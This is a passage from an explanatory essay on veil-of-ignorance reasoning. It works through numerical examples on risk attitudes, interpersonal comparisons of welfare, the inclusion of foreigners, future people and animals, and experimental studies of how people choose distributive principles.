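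On Stefánsson's account, a person with this preference values chances themselves. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to one half is worth more to them than raising it from one half to 1. The value of winning can then depend on how likely it was. Behind the veil, the chance of being in a group is the share of people who belong to it, so the value of being in a well-off group can depend on how many people are worse off. The sum becomes:

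value of D = α₁ × u(X₁ in D) + … + αₙ × u(Xₙ in D)

D is the distribution, X₁ to Xₙ are the groups in it, and α₁ to αₙ are their shares of the population. We get back to utilitarianism only if we assume that the value of being in a group is the same in every distribution. This means that once we know who got what, the chances no longer matter. For example, if a patient dies because someone else received the hospital's only kidney, it makes no difference whether he had a fair chance of getting it. Stefánsson proves that anyone who accepts this, along with some standard assumptions, must be indifferent between the two coins. Ordinary prioritarianism also rules out aversion to ambiguity, so the chooser ends up with a form of egalitarianism.

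The result doesn't show how much equality matters, so it doesn't decide between P, Q and R. It also holds only if the chooser could be unsure about the chance of being Ana. If that chance is a moral weight, as Harsanyi suggested, the chooser has nothing to be unsure of. Stefánsson points out that utilitarians can reverse the argument and conclude that a rational chooser doesn't mind ambiguity. He adds that the veil may depend too much on subtle modelling choices to settle the debate.

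### Multiplying over identities

The averages so far involve adding. A chooser can instead take a geometric average over identities, which for three people means multiplying their utilities and taking the cube root. That gives 4.38 for P, 6 for Q and 5 for R. Taking a root doesn't change the order, so this is the Nash rule with a fallback of zero.

One argument for multiplying utilities instead of adding them is that it is hard to put different people's utilities on one scale. Suppose we multiply all Cleo's utilities by 10. The sums for P, Q and R change from 21, 19 and 15 to 30, 55 and 60, so a chooser who adds now prefers R to P. The products all become ten times as large, so Q still has the largest. A chooser who multiplies therefore doesn't need to know how Cleo's units compare with Ana's, but does need to know what each person would get without an agreement, and multiplies their gains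 over that fallback. If Cleo's fallback is 3.5 in her original units, P leaves her worse off and is ruled out, and R beats Q by 37.5 to 27.

The geometric average is also arguably a compromise between adding and maximin. If we rescale the three people's utilities so that each gets 1 under Q, then Ana, Ben and Cleo get 1.56, 1 and 0.25 under P, and 0.56, 0.83 and 1.25 under R. Q now has both the highest average and the highest minimum. Such a rescaling always exists if the chooser may pick lotteries between options and some option leaves everyone better off than the fallback. But we choose the rescaling to produce this agreement. If Cleo really is worse off than Ana under Q, giving them both a 1 hides the difference that a defender of maximin cares about.

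The standard objection to multiplying people's expected utilities is that it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Suppose one option gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, and another gives Ana 1 and Ben 9. Both have a product of 9, so the chooser is indifferent between them. A coin toss between the two gives each person an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25, so the chooser prefers the toss to either option. Independence rules this out, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one.

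It also causes trouble after the toss. If the coin favours Ana, the chooser is back to a product of 9 and would rather toss again, even if that meant giving up a little of everyone's utility. The usual defence is that the chooser should stick to the original plan, under which Ben has already had his fair chance. That defence works for a couple deciding where to live or a committee sharing a budget, but accepting it means treating the geometric average as a fair procedure for several people and giving up the idea that the average describes what one rational person would want.

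Multiplying only after the coin has landed avoids the inconsistency. The chooser then maximises the expected logarithm of utility, which satisfies all four conditions. But the coin toss is now no better than giving the 9 to Ana outright, so the method loses the fairness that made it attractive.

### Whether reason requires an attitude

The best argument that reason does require a particular attitude to risk comes from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all maximise expected utility, a chooser who does the same and never overrules a unanimous preference has to add up their utilities. The chooser's only caution about risk is then the caution already expressed in each person's own choices. The problems that Nebel finds for Buchak's chooser show what can go wrong when a chooser adds more caution.

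But this argument assumes that if everyone prefers a gamble, we should respect that preference. People can reasonably reject this assumption when the gamble is certain to leave somebody with nothing.

Ordinary caution is also different from caution behind the veil. When the New Yorker turns down the job in Chicago, he gives up his own prospects to avoid a risk to himself, and he is entitled to be more or less careful than his neighbours. Caution behind the veil makes some people worse off to protect others. In the move from Q to R, Ana loses 4 and Ben loses 1 so that Cleo can gain 1.

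Consistency rules out some attitudes to risk for the chooser, and most people would reject others, such as using maximin in everyday life. The designer has to choose from those that remain. A designer who replaces r(p) = p² with r(p) = p³ has decided that Cleo's extra unit is worth what Ana and Ben lose, and needs to be able to explain that decision to Ana.

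## How the chooser compares lives unlike their own

Ana could also ask how anyone knows what a unit of Cleo's welfare is worth. The chooser has so far accepted the figures in the table of P, Q and R, which assumes that a 6 for one person is as good as a 6 for another. Bentham told his readers to add up welfare, but in a passage quoted by Binmore (2009) in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one person's happiness to another's.

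To fill in the table, the chooser has to decide whether they would rather be Ana under P or Cleo under Q, with Cleo's tastes as well as her circumstances. A preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another is called an extended preference.

### What a different scale does

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish two kinds of interpersonal comparison. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, for example that people today are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A unit comparison is a judgement about how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's. Someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. Maximin requires only level comparisons, while maximising average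 well-being requires unit comparisons.

Suppose a second observer thinks about Cleo's life and decides that each of her units is worth twice what the first observer thought.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 168 |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 6 | 432 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 250 |

Q now has the highest sum instead of P, and maximin now selects Q instead of R, even though the two observers have the same attitude to risk and know the same facts about all three people. A smaller disagreement would have changed both results. Maximin switches to Q once Cleo's figures rise by more than a quarter, and Q has the highest sum once they rise by more than two thirds.

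The Nash rule still picks Q, since doubling Cleo's utilities doubles all three products. If her fallback isn't zero, it doubles too, and so does her gain over it.

However, the Nash rule ignores how much anyone gains in absolute terms. In the original table, raising Cleo from 4 to 8 under Q while cutting Ana from 9 to 4.5 would leave the product at 216, whether Cleo's extra units are relief from constant pain or a slightly better sofa. The rule also can't take account of who is worse off, since that requires comparing people's levels of well-being.

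### Harsanyi's causal argument

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) quotes the phrase "imaginative empathy" for Harsanyi's method of comparing lives. An observer imagines having another person's position, education, values and tastes, and asks what they would then prefer. Two observers could do this carefully and still disagree about whose life they would rather have. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough about where preferences come from.

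Suppose one person would choose a life of adventure along with a taste for adventure, and another would choose a quiet life along with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi's argument then goes as follows:

1. Each person's preference has causes, such as their genes and upbringing.
2. The same psychological laws apply to everyone, so anyone with the same causes would have the same preference.
3. We can therefore include the causes in the description of each life. One option is now adventure, the taste for it and the whole history that produced the taste, and the other is the corresponding package for the quiet life.
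4. Nothing is left to make the two people differ, so they must rank the packages alike.

If this worked, the multipliers in Harsanyi's theorem would be the same for every observer, and psychologists could in principle discover them.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, accepts that the same laws may apply to everyone but rejects the last step. He illustrates the mistake with a person whose preferences between comfort and excitement depend on their age:

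U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

Here c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, so comfort matters more as they get older. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.81 at age 30 and 3.93 at age 60, using natural logarithms. It would be easy to conclude that the person prefers being 60. But we can divide the formula by t/100:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) × log e

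At any given age, V ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as U does, but V falls from 12.70 at age 30 to 6.55 at age 60. Both formulas describe the same preferences equally well, so we can't infer from the rise in U or the fall in V whether the person wants to be older. Age affects the person's preferences between comfort and excitement, but those aren't preferences about age.

The same is true of whole lives. With a complete psychology, we might know how a person with any given upbringing would rank every life. We would then have one ranking for each upbringing, but no way to combine them into a single ranking that everyone shares.

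Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some small chance of adding to knowledge. He realises that he wouldn't care about this if he were the adviser, and he expects that she, with her different values, has the opposite preference. Adding each person's upbringing to the description of their life doesn't settle which life is better, because Broome still judges both lives by the values his own upbringing gave him. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm claimed that a cause of people's preferences no longer shapes their choice once it is part of what they are choosing between, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

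Broome is right, and this is a serious problem for the veil. If we hide from him whether he will be the academic or the adviser but let him keep his values, he will still rate the academic's life more highly. If we hide his values too, he has no basis for comparing the two lives. The designer could supply him with values, but the designer would then be making the comparison.

Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed in with the causal one. If Ana had all of Cleo's characteristics, nothing of Ana would be left. Living as Cleo would therefore be exactly as good for Ana, Ben or anyone else as it is for Cleo. If rational, well-informed people prefer whichever life is better, they must all have the same extended preferences.

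Broome disagrees only with the assumption about what rational people prefer. He thinks some lives are objectively better than others but doubts that every pair of lives can be ranked this way. The academic's life contains more discovery and the adviser's more luxury, and there may be no fact about how much luxury is worth a given amount of discovery. If there isn't, two people can weigh them differently without either being irrational or badly informed.

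The argument does better if only one thing makes a life good. Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes seems to think of that thing as the feeling of satisfaction. If satisfaction is all that matters, the chooser only has to judge which life is more satisfying, and that question has a right answer, even if it is hard to find. But Broome values knowledge for more than the satisfaction it gives him, and he would have to give up that view before accepting the answer.

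### Other sources of a common scale

People might agree on a scale because they learned it from each other. Ken Binmore (2006), an economist and game theorist, thinks the original position appeals to people because it resembles a principle they "already unconsciously apply every day". He regards fairness as a social norm that evolved to settle matters such as how to share food, much as countries settled on which side of the road to drive on. He thinks social evolution also shapes extended preferences, which he calls "empathetic preferences", so that people in the same society come to compare lives in much the same way.

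This would explain, without Harsanyi's causal argument, how observers agree. But it assumes that the observers share a culture, so it doesn't help when Ana and Cleo come from different ones. A shared scale may also be unjust. Suppose the landowners in Cleo's village have always treated a labourer's hardship as half as important as their own. Children there, including the labourers' children, may learn to compare lives this way, and a chooser from the village would apply the scale without suspecting that it is unjust.

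Binmore could accept this, because he doesn't claim that evolution makes a scale right. Binmore (2001) calls the case for using the original position "entirely pragmatic", because we have the tool by nature and may as well use it. That is a reasonable defence when people already accept the scale and want to settle a dispute, but it doesn't answer Cleo if her complaint is about the scale itself.

Adler doesn't expect observers to agree. He also thinks empathy is the wrong way to compare lives, for two reasons. First, Ana may not be able to have some of Cleo's characteristics without ceasing to be Ana, in which case she can't fully imagine herself in Cleo's place. Second, Ana may prefer one life to another for reasons that have nothing to do with how well off the person is. For example, she might rather be a poor but honest clerk than a happy swindler because she disapproves of swindling.

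Greaves and Lederman think the first of these problems is less serious than it looks, because people can have preferences about situations they know they aren't in. Someone who knows she will stay sick can prefer to be well, and someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing she is neither.

Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for the person living the life. Ana asks what she would want for Cleo if she cared about her, rather than what it would be like to be Cleo, and draws on her own judgements about who is better off. Adler bases interpersonal comparisons on the views of many sympathetic observers, and allows that some pairs of lives may be unranked.

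A simple way to combine observers' judgments is to accept only those they all share. The two observers in the example disagree about whether P or Q has the higher average, but they agree that both are higher than R, so they can rule out R. If they use maximin, they agree only that P is worst, so they can rule out P. But if a third observer multiplies Cleo's original figures by 6, the sums for P, Q and R become 26, 39 and 40. R then has the highest average, and the three observers no longer agree on how to rank any two policies by average. Someone has to decide whether to include this observer, or how much weight to give them, and people with different perspectives will disagree about that too.

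Greaves and Lederman object that Adler's comparisons between different people are really beliefs about who is better off. They are criticizing the attempt to explain well-being entirely in terms of preferences, and relying on such beliefs abandons that attempt. A designer who only needs a scale for comparing lives may not mind, but still needs some account of what makes such a belief correct.

They also doubt that the attempt can succeed with genuine preferences. Their example, adapted from Broome, is Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires Olga to rank the lives Neil might lead exactly as Neil does. But she may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had them, she would want them to be frustrated. She would then rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. This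 need not involve any mistake about the facts or any inconsistency. The principle of acceptance therefore doesn't follow from ordinary rationality, and someone who wants to keep it has to choose among unattractive options:

- If rational preferences only have to be consistent and well informed, observers can overrule Neil about his own life. The theory may then imply that a job is better for him even though he would rather not have it.
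- We could add that rational observers never contradict the facts about who is better off. This restores the principle of acceptance, but whenever two rational observers disagree about two lives, there can be no fact about which is better. In a country of millions, at least one person probably thinks education is bad for people. If that person is rational, a life with more education is neither better than an otherwise identical life with less nor equally good.
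- We could require rational preferences to match the facts exactly. Everyone would then agree, but the facts were supposed to come from the preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone whose mathematical beliefs are true.

One suggestion is to measure how well off people are by how high their situation comes in their own ranking of all possible situations. This treats everyone's favourite situation as equally good, even if one person is capable of much more enjoyment than another. Another is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, but few philosophers have worked this out in any detail.

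A designer can avoid these problems by not relying on preferences. Broome is sure that we can compare how well off people are, and thinks we need some basis other than preferences for doing so. But Olga or Neil may reject whatever basis the designer chooses, whether it is happiness or a list of valuable things.

### When everyone accepts the scale

A veil can give troubling results even if everyone agrees how well off each person is. John Roemer argued in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance* that a completed version of Harsanyi's model implies that resources should be taken from disabled people and given to able-bodied ones. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer corrected and extended the argument in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (2004).

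They keep the principle of acceptance and add a condition they call neutrality, which says that the observer prefers being one person with a given amount of wealth to being another with some other amount exactly when the first person would be better off. The observer has no other reason to prefer being either of them, such as their sex, religion or politics. This fixes the multipliers that Harsanyi had left open.

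In their example, Bob has a disability and needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off, through no fault of his own. Suppose there is $60,000 to divide, and each $1,000 gives Andrea one unit of welfare and Bob half a unit. If both are neutral about risk, the observer maximises average welfare and gives Andrea everything, for an average of 30. Dividing the money equally gives an average of 22.5, and making them equally well off, with $20,000 for Andrea and $40,000 for Bob, gives 20.

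If Andrea and Bob are cautious about risk, the observer has to be cautious too. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer find that the observer still gives Andrea more money if they are slightly cautious, and gives Bob more only if they are very cautious. The next table shows this for the same $60,000.

| What the observer maximises | Andrea | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | $60,000 | $0 |
| Average square root of welfare | $40,000 | $20,000 |
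| Average logarithm of welfare | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Lowest welfare | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Maximising the average logarithm is the same as using the Nash rule with a fallback of zero. Andrea and Bob get half the money each. If a disability meant that Bob needed ten times as much as Andrea, his units would be smaller, but the split would stay the same because the rule doesn't depend on their size.

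Moreno-Ternero and Roemer get a similar result for a veil proposed by Dworkin. People behind it know their own attitude to risk but not how well they will turn wealth into welfare, and they have equal means to insure themselves against bad luck. With square-root utilities, Andrea ends up with two thirds of the wealth and Bob with one third. Each has reason to buy insurance that pays out if they turn out to be Andrea, because money would be more useful to them in that case.

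These results depend on the strong assumptions that the amount of wealth is fixed and that people care only about their own share. Harsanyi's model also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risks measured in welfare. Otherwise, no preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can satisfy both acceptance and neutrality, a point Roemer missed in his first version. When attitudes differ, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer have the observer work out the best division from each person's point of view and then average the divisions.

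The example also assumes that Bob's disability makes every dollar less useful to him. Suppose instead that he needs equipment costing $20,000, after which money does as much for him as it does for Andrea. An observer who maximises the average square root of welfare now gives Bob $40,000 and Andrea $20,000. The veil therefore doesn't always favour the able-bodied. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer claim only that it can't be relied on to give disabled people at least as much as others. They still consider it impartial, but conclude that anyone who wants this priority has to add another principle, and they propose solidarity.

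### Comparing resources instead

Rawls's choosers avoid extended preferences by comparing people's shares of primary goods. They can see that Cleo has a lower income than Ana without imagining what it is like to be either of them. The comparison also leaves out Olga's opinion of bankers.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer object that Rawls "stacks the deck" by hiding how common different preferences are. They argue that if primary goods are what matter to people, choosers who knew everyone's preferences would settle on primary goods themselves. Rawls worried that such choosers would favour the most common preferences. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer answer that a chooser who wanted to give more money to people with a common preference would have to divide it among many people. This answer applies to money but not to laws, since a law that favours the majority religion benefits all its members at once.

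Comparing only resources disadvantages people with unusual needs. If Andrea and Bob have $60,000 to divide and equal shares of the other primary goods, the difference principle gives them $30,000 each. Even if Bob is only half as well off as Andrea with that money, neither is worse off by Rawls's measure. Amartya Sen objected that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user with an average income, for example, may be unable to get to work or visit friends. Sen proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

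Sen's measure takes account of Bob's disability, but someone has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. Olga and Neil would probably give different weights to the ability to study and the ability to earn.

Rawls set serious disability aside at first by assuming that all citizens can take part in social cooperation throughout their lives. In *Justice as Fairness*, he adds that legislators can provide medical care later, once they know how common different illnesses are and what treatment costs. That is sensible, but to decide how much of one person's income to spend on another's care, legislators will still have to compare what the first person loses with what the second gains.

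## Who the chooser might turn out to be

Legislators who weigh one person's income against another's medical care have already decided that both people count. The designer of a veil of ignorance makes the same decision in advance, by listing the people the chooser might turn out to be. Suppose a fourth person, Dov, lives across the border from Ana, Ben and Cleo, and their choice of policy affects him too. He gets 1 under P, 2 under Q and 8 under R.

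| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 84 | 1 |
| Q | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 21 | 432 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 23 | 1,000 | 5 |

Without Dov, the highest sum selects P, the Nash rule selects Q, and maximin selects R. With him on the list, all three rules select R, although nothing has changed for the other three people. If Eli is on the list instead of Dov, and gets 20 under P and 0.5 under each of the other policies, all three rules select P.

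The chooser can't decide whether Dov belongs on the list of people they might turn out to be. Someone who might be Ana, Ben or Cleo, but never Dov, has no self-interested reason to give up anything for him, however impartial they are among the three. An earlier choice behind another veil, about whom to include, wouldn't solve this, because that chooser would need a list too and would have a self-interested reason to include Dov only if he was already on it.

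A designer might compromise by giving Dov's utility a weight w of less than 1. The sums are then 21 + w, 19 + 2w and 15 + 8w, and R beats P only when w is above 6/7. Someone who thinks a foreigner matters four fifths as much as a neighbour would still end up with P.

### Rawls's list and Nussbaum's objection

Rawls's choosers represent the members of a single society, which he treats as closed, with no relations to other societies. He leaves those relations to a later agreement between peoples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equality within the society rests on the capacities Rawls calls the two moral powers.

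In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that a minimum of these capacities is enough for full protection, and that having more of them brings no extra protection. He compares this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it wherever they lie. Infants count because they will normally develop the capacities. Rawls doesn't claim that people who lack the capacities have no rights. He thinks cruelty to animals is wrong, but he places our duties to animals outside his theory of justice.

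The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that a theory of justice can't safely leave people with severe cognitive disabilities, people in poorer countries and animals until later. In her view, social contract theories confuse who chooses the principles with whom the principles are for. They imagine people of roughly equal ability agreeing on principles for mutual advantage, and then treat the interests of those same people as the subject of justice. The other groups have no part in the agreement, so their claims come up only once the basic principles are in place.

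Rawls could separate the two questions more easily than this suggests, because his choosers are trustees. A trustee can act for someone who will never be able to reason about justice, as legal guardians do. The veil would work just as well if Dov had a severe cognitive disability. Dov would be off the list because Rawls thinks justice consists of fair terms between people who cooperate. Rawls has a reason to keep that idea, since his best argument for the difference principle is reciprocity, which applies much less to someone who can't return a benefit.

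Adding Dov to the list also causes trouble for maximin. Suppose he is the worst-off person, and another million dollars of care would raise his well-being from 1 to 1.01. A chooser who applies maximin to well-being spends the million, and keeps spending millions as long as Dov remains the worst off and improves at all. Nussbaum avoids this in most cases by giving everyone a claim to an adequate level of certain capabilities, rather than maximising the lowest level. This helps less when no amount of care would bring someone up to the adequate level.

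### Asking outsiders and counting them

Amartya Sen objects to the closed list for a different reason. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he distinguishes closed impartiality, in which only a group's members take part in judging fairly between themselves, from open impartiality, which also consults disinterested people elsewhere. He takes the original position as an example of the first and Adam Smith's impartial spectator as an example of the second. The assumption behind closed impartiality is common. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, observes that political philosophers influenced by social contract theory typically let only the participants in a scheme of cooperation decide how to run it.

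Sen objects that the original position is parochial. The veil removes each member's private interests, but the procedure doesn't force the group to examine beliefs that all its members share. He borrows an example from Smith, who pointed out that even Plato and Aristotle defended the Athenian practice of infanticide. They didn't know of societies that functioned well without it. Sen's more extreme example is the Taliban's demand that only Islamic clerics committed to the Shariah should try Osama bin Laden. The clerics might have done bin Laden no personal favours, but they would all have judged him by the same religious code.

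Sen also argues for looking beyond a country's borders because people have ties and obligations to foreigners, and because one country's wars and trade affect lives in others. Both are reasons to count Dov's interests, whereas the Athenian example is a reason to ask for his opinion. A designer can do either without the other. Dov might explain how his country manages without some harsh custom, which could lead Ana, Ben and Cleo to revise their three columns without adding his. They could also add his column without ever speaking to him.

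Riley (2011) replies in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice* that an outsider may or may not see more clearly than the locals, and that the whole purpose of Rawls's model is impartiality. Elmore (2025) argues in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* that Rawls's theory has room for outside views in public reasoning and in reflective equilibrium. Sen objects only to the procedure. He accepts that reflective equilibrium has no such borders, and says it would be preposterous to call Rawls parochial.

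The reply is a good defence of Rawls's theory as a whole. His choosers know general facts about societies, including the fact that people can live well without killing infants. But someone has to give them these facts, and an Athenian designer would have given them the wrong ones in good faith. The procedure doesn't require that designer to ask a foreigner, so Sen is right that it offers no guarantee.

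Dov needs more than a hearing if his complaint is about what the policy does to him. The philosopher Thomas Pogge puts all the world's people behind one veil. According to Riley, Pogge thinks the choosers would support at least a global tax on extracting non-renewable resources, to benefit the world's poorest. Sen calls a worldwide contract "deeply unrealistic". Riley answers that the contract is hypothetical, so it doesn't require a world assembly. That seems right about the thought experiment, though collecting the tax would require real institutions.

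### People who may never exist

The people a chooser might turn out to be can include future people, even though they can't be consulted. Rawls rejects imagining the choosers as an assembly of everyone who will or could ever live, because he thinks this is too far-fetched to guide anyone's judgement. His choosers belong to one generation, and their savings principle protects later people but doesn't specify how many of them there should be.

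Sen argues that the number of participants matters because the choice of institutions affects who is born. Suppose one set of institutions leads to a population of 5 million, and another leads to the same 5 million and a million more. If the original position includes all 6 million and they choose the first set, a million of the participants never exist. If it includes only the 5 million and they choose the second, a million people live under institutions they had no part in choosing. Sen concludes that nobody can guarantee a coherent list of participants in advance.

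Riley replies that we can coherently ask how the generation now alive would reason behind the veil, without representing every possible person. This is enough for some questions, such as freedom of conscience, which a trustee will want whether the citizen is one of 5 million or one of 6 million, but not for choices about the size of the population.

Suppose one policy produces four people with a utility of 9 each and another produces ten people with a utility of 5 each. A chooser who is certain to exist prefers the smaller population, because 9 is more than 5. Some writers welcomed this result as a way to avoid what Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who always prefers the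 larger total well-being has to accept this claim.

Parfit objected that a chooser who is certain to exist isn't impartial. If a policy affects how many people will exist, choosing it while assuming that one will exist is like choosing a rule that harms women while assuming that one will be a man.

He adds an example to show where the assumption leads. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. A chooser certain to exist in one of the hells prefers Hell Two, since it spares them a day. Yet Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering, and the chooser gives this no weight. The example counts equally against the view that we should maximise average utility whatever the size of the population.

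The obvious remedy is to let the chooser risk never existing. Suppose the chooser has an equal chance of being any of ten possible people. All ten exist under the second policy, but only four under the first. If v is the value the chooser places on never existing, the smaller population is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × v, and the larger is worth 5.

| Value of never existing (v) | Four people at 9 | Ten people at 5 | Choice |
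|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 5 | Larger population |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5 | Larger population |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5 | Smaller population |

The choice changes when v reaches about 2.33. In general, if M people are possible and n of them exist, the value of a policy is:

(1/M) × (u₁ + … + uₙ + (M − n) × v) = v + (1/M) × ((u₁ − v) + … + (uₙ − v))

The right-hand side shows that M doesn't affect the ranking, as long as the same pool of possible people is used throughout. The ranking depends on how far each existing person's utility is above or below v. If v is zero, the chooser wants the highest total, which leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a hundred people at 0.4 have a total utility of 40, which is more than the 36 of the four people at 9. Raising v avoids this, but then adding a life with a utility between zero and v makes the outcome worse, even though that life is worth living.

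This version does give the right answer about the two hells. If v is zero and there are ten million possible people, the chooser has a one-in-a-million chance of agony in Hell One and is certain to be in agony in Hell Two, so the chooser prefers Hell One.

Parfit nevertheless rejects the remedy. He says we can imagine a different history in which we were never born, but we can't suppose that we never exist in the actual history of the world. We therefore can't ask what it would be rational to choose on that supposition. He concludes that the method is unsuitable for deciding how many people there should be.

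*Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) still defends using a veil in this field. Rawls's idea of a trustee suggests a way around Parfit's difficulty. A trustee could draw one of ten files at random, each describing a possible person, and ask which policy is better for that person. The trustee exists whatever happens, and so never has to imagine not existing.

But the trustee still needs a value for v. Parfit thinks we can say that bringing someone into existence can be good for them without having to say that never existing would have been worse for them. If he is right, the trustee can't derive the number from the person's own well-being. The designer has to decide how good a life must be for creating it to improve the world, which is most of what the chooser was supposed to work out.

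### All sentient beings

Some people want the chooser to consider that they might turn out to be any creature that can feel. They argue that you could have been born as any sentient being, so birth is much like leaving a veil of ignorance. They conclude that you should want a world that is good for all sentient beings, which means opposing factory farming.

Including animals among those the chooser might turn out to be can reverse a decision. Suppose a country has ten hens for every person, and banning cages would raise each hen's well-being by 3 while higher egg prices would lower each person's by 1. A chooser who could only be a person would keep the cages. If the chooser might also be a hen, the ban produces a gain of 30 for every 1 lost. Even if the designer thinks a hen's unit is worth only a tenth of a person's, the gains still outweigh the losses by 3 to 1.

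Including hens also makes comparison harder. Harsanyi's observer is supposed to rank lotteries over a hen's possible lives as the hen would, but hens don't rank lotteries. Rawls's primary goods are no easier to apply, because a hen has no use for an income or the right to hold office. Parfit notes that Rawls himself thought his method wasn't suitable for deciding how to treat animals.

Critics of the argument from birth reply that nobody exists before birth. They hold that a mind begins when a brain starts to produce it, so there was no earlier self that could have gone into a hen instead. On this view, Ana could not have been a hen, because any hen would have been a different individual, and the advice about what to want before birth applies to no one.

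This is a convincing reply to the claim that birth is really a lottery, but Ana couldn't have been Cleo either. If the veil needed an earlier self that could have become either of them, it would fail for people as well as for hens. Rawls avoids the problem because his original position only represents which reasons count. Ana can leave out any reason that depends on her being Ana while still knowing who she is, just as a judge can ignore that she likes one of the parties.

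Ana can leave out her species in the same way. She can then no longer say that she might have been a hen, so she needs another reason to put hens on the list. She might think that pain is bad whoever feels it. That is a strong reason, but it gives hens a claim on her before she imagines any veil. The veil can then help her work out how much people should pay for eggs.

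## What people and language models choose behind an experimental veil

Rawls and Harsanyi used argument to work out what a person behind the veil would choose. Since the 1980s, researchers have also studied what real people choose, usually by having them pick a rule before they learn their position under it. The participants still know who they are, but not which share of the money or medicine they will get.

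### Income principles

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students began by studying four principles for distributing income:

- Maximise the lowest income, which is roughly Rawls's difference principle.
- Maximise the average income, which is roughly Harsanyi's view.
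- Maximise the average, but guarantee a minimum income that the group sets.
- Maximise the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In most of the experiments, the students then practised on sample distributions. Each picked a principle, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. In one round, a student who drew the lowest class got $1.30 under the first principle, $0.60 under the second and $1.20 under the third with its minimum income set at $12,000.

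The five students then discussed which principle to adopt as a group, usually for about 25 minutes, and could propose principles of their own. They knew the stakes were now higher and, in most versions, that each of them would get a random place in an income distribution that fitted the group's principle. They didn't know which distributions were available. In most versions a principle had to win a unanimous secret ballot, and if the group couldn't agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

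Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise average income without conditions, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Only seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to reach it, all of them in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly made students vote after five minutes.

Most groups worried about people going hungry, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to get rich. The principle they chose resembles the income part of restricted utility, which Rawls ranked below his own two principles and above average utility. Their choice is some evidence against the difference principle, but it is little evidence about Rawls's case for equal liberties, because none of the options threatened anyone's freedom. The students also didn't have to live on the minimum they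 chose, so the experiments are a weak test of what people could accept for a lifetime.

Groups that agree on a guaranteed minimum must still decide how high to set it. In the table of P, Q and R, a minimum utility of 1 selects P, a minimum of 4 selects Q and a minimum of 5 selects R. The minimum incomes that the groups chose ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with an average of about $10,900 in North America and $19,700 in Poland.

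These experiments had no comparison group of people who already knew their positions, so they show what people choose behind a veil but not how much the veil changed their choices.

### Lives and ventilators

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil changes people's later moral judgments, in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a sixth person into its path. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a 5/6 chance of living, compared with 1/6 for not pushing. They then judged whether pushing was morally acceptable, and were more likely to approve of it than participants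 who had not done the exercise. The researchers found the same pattern with a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity.

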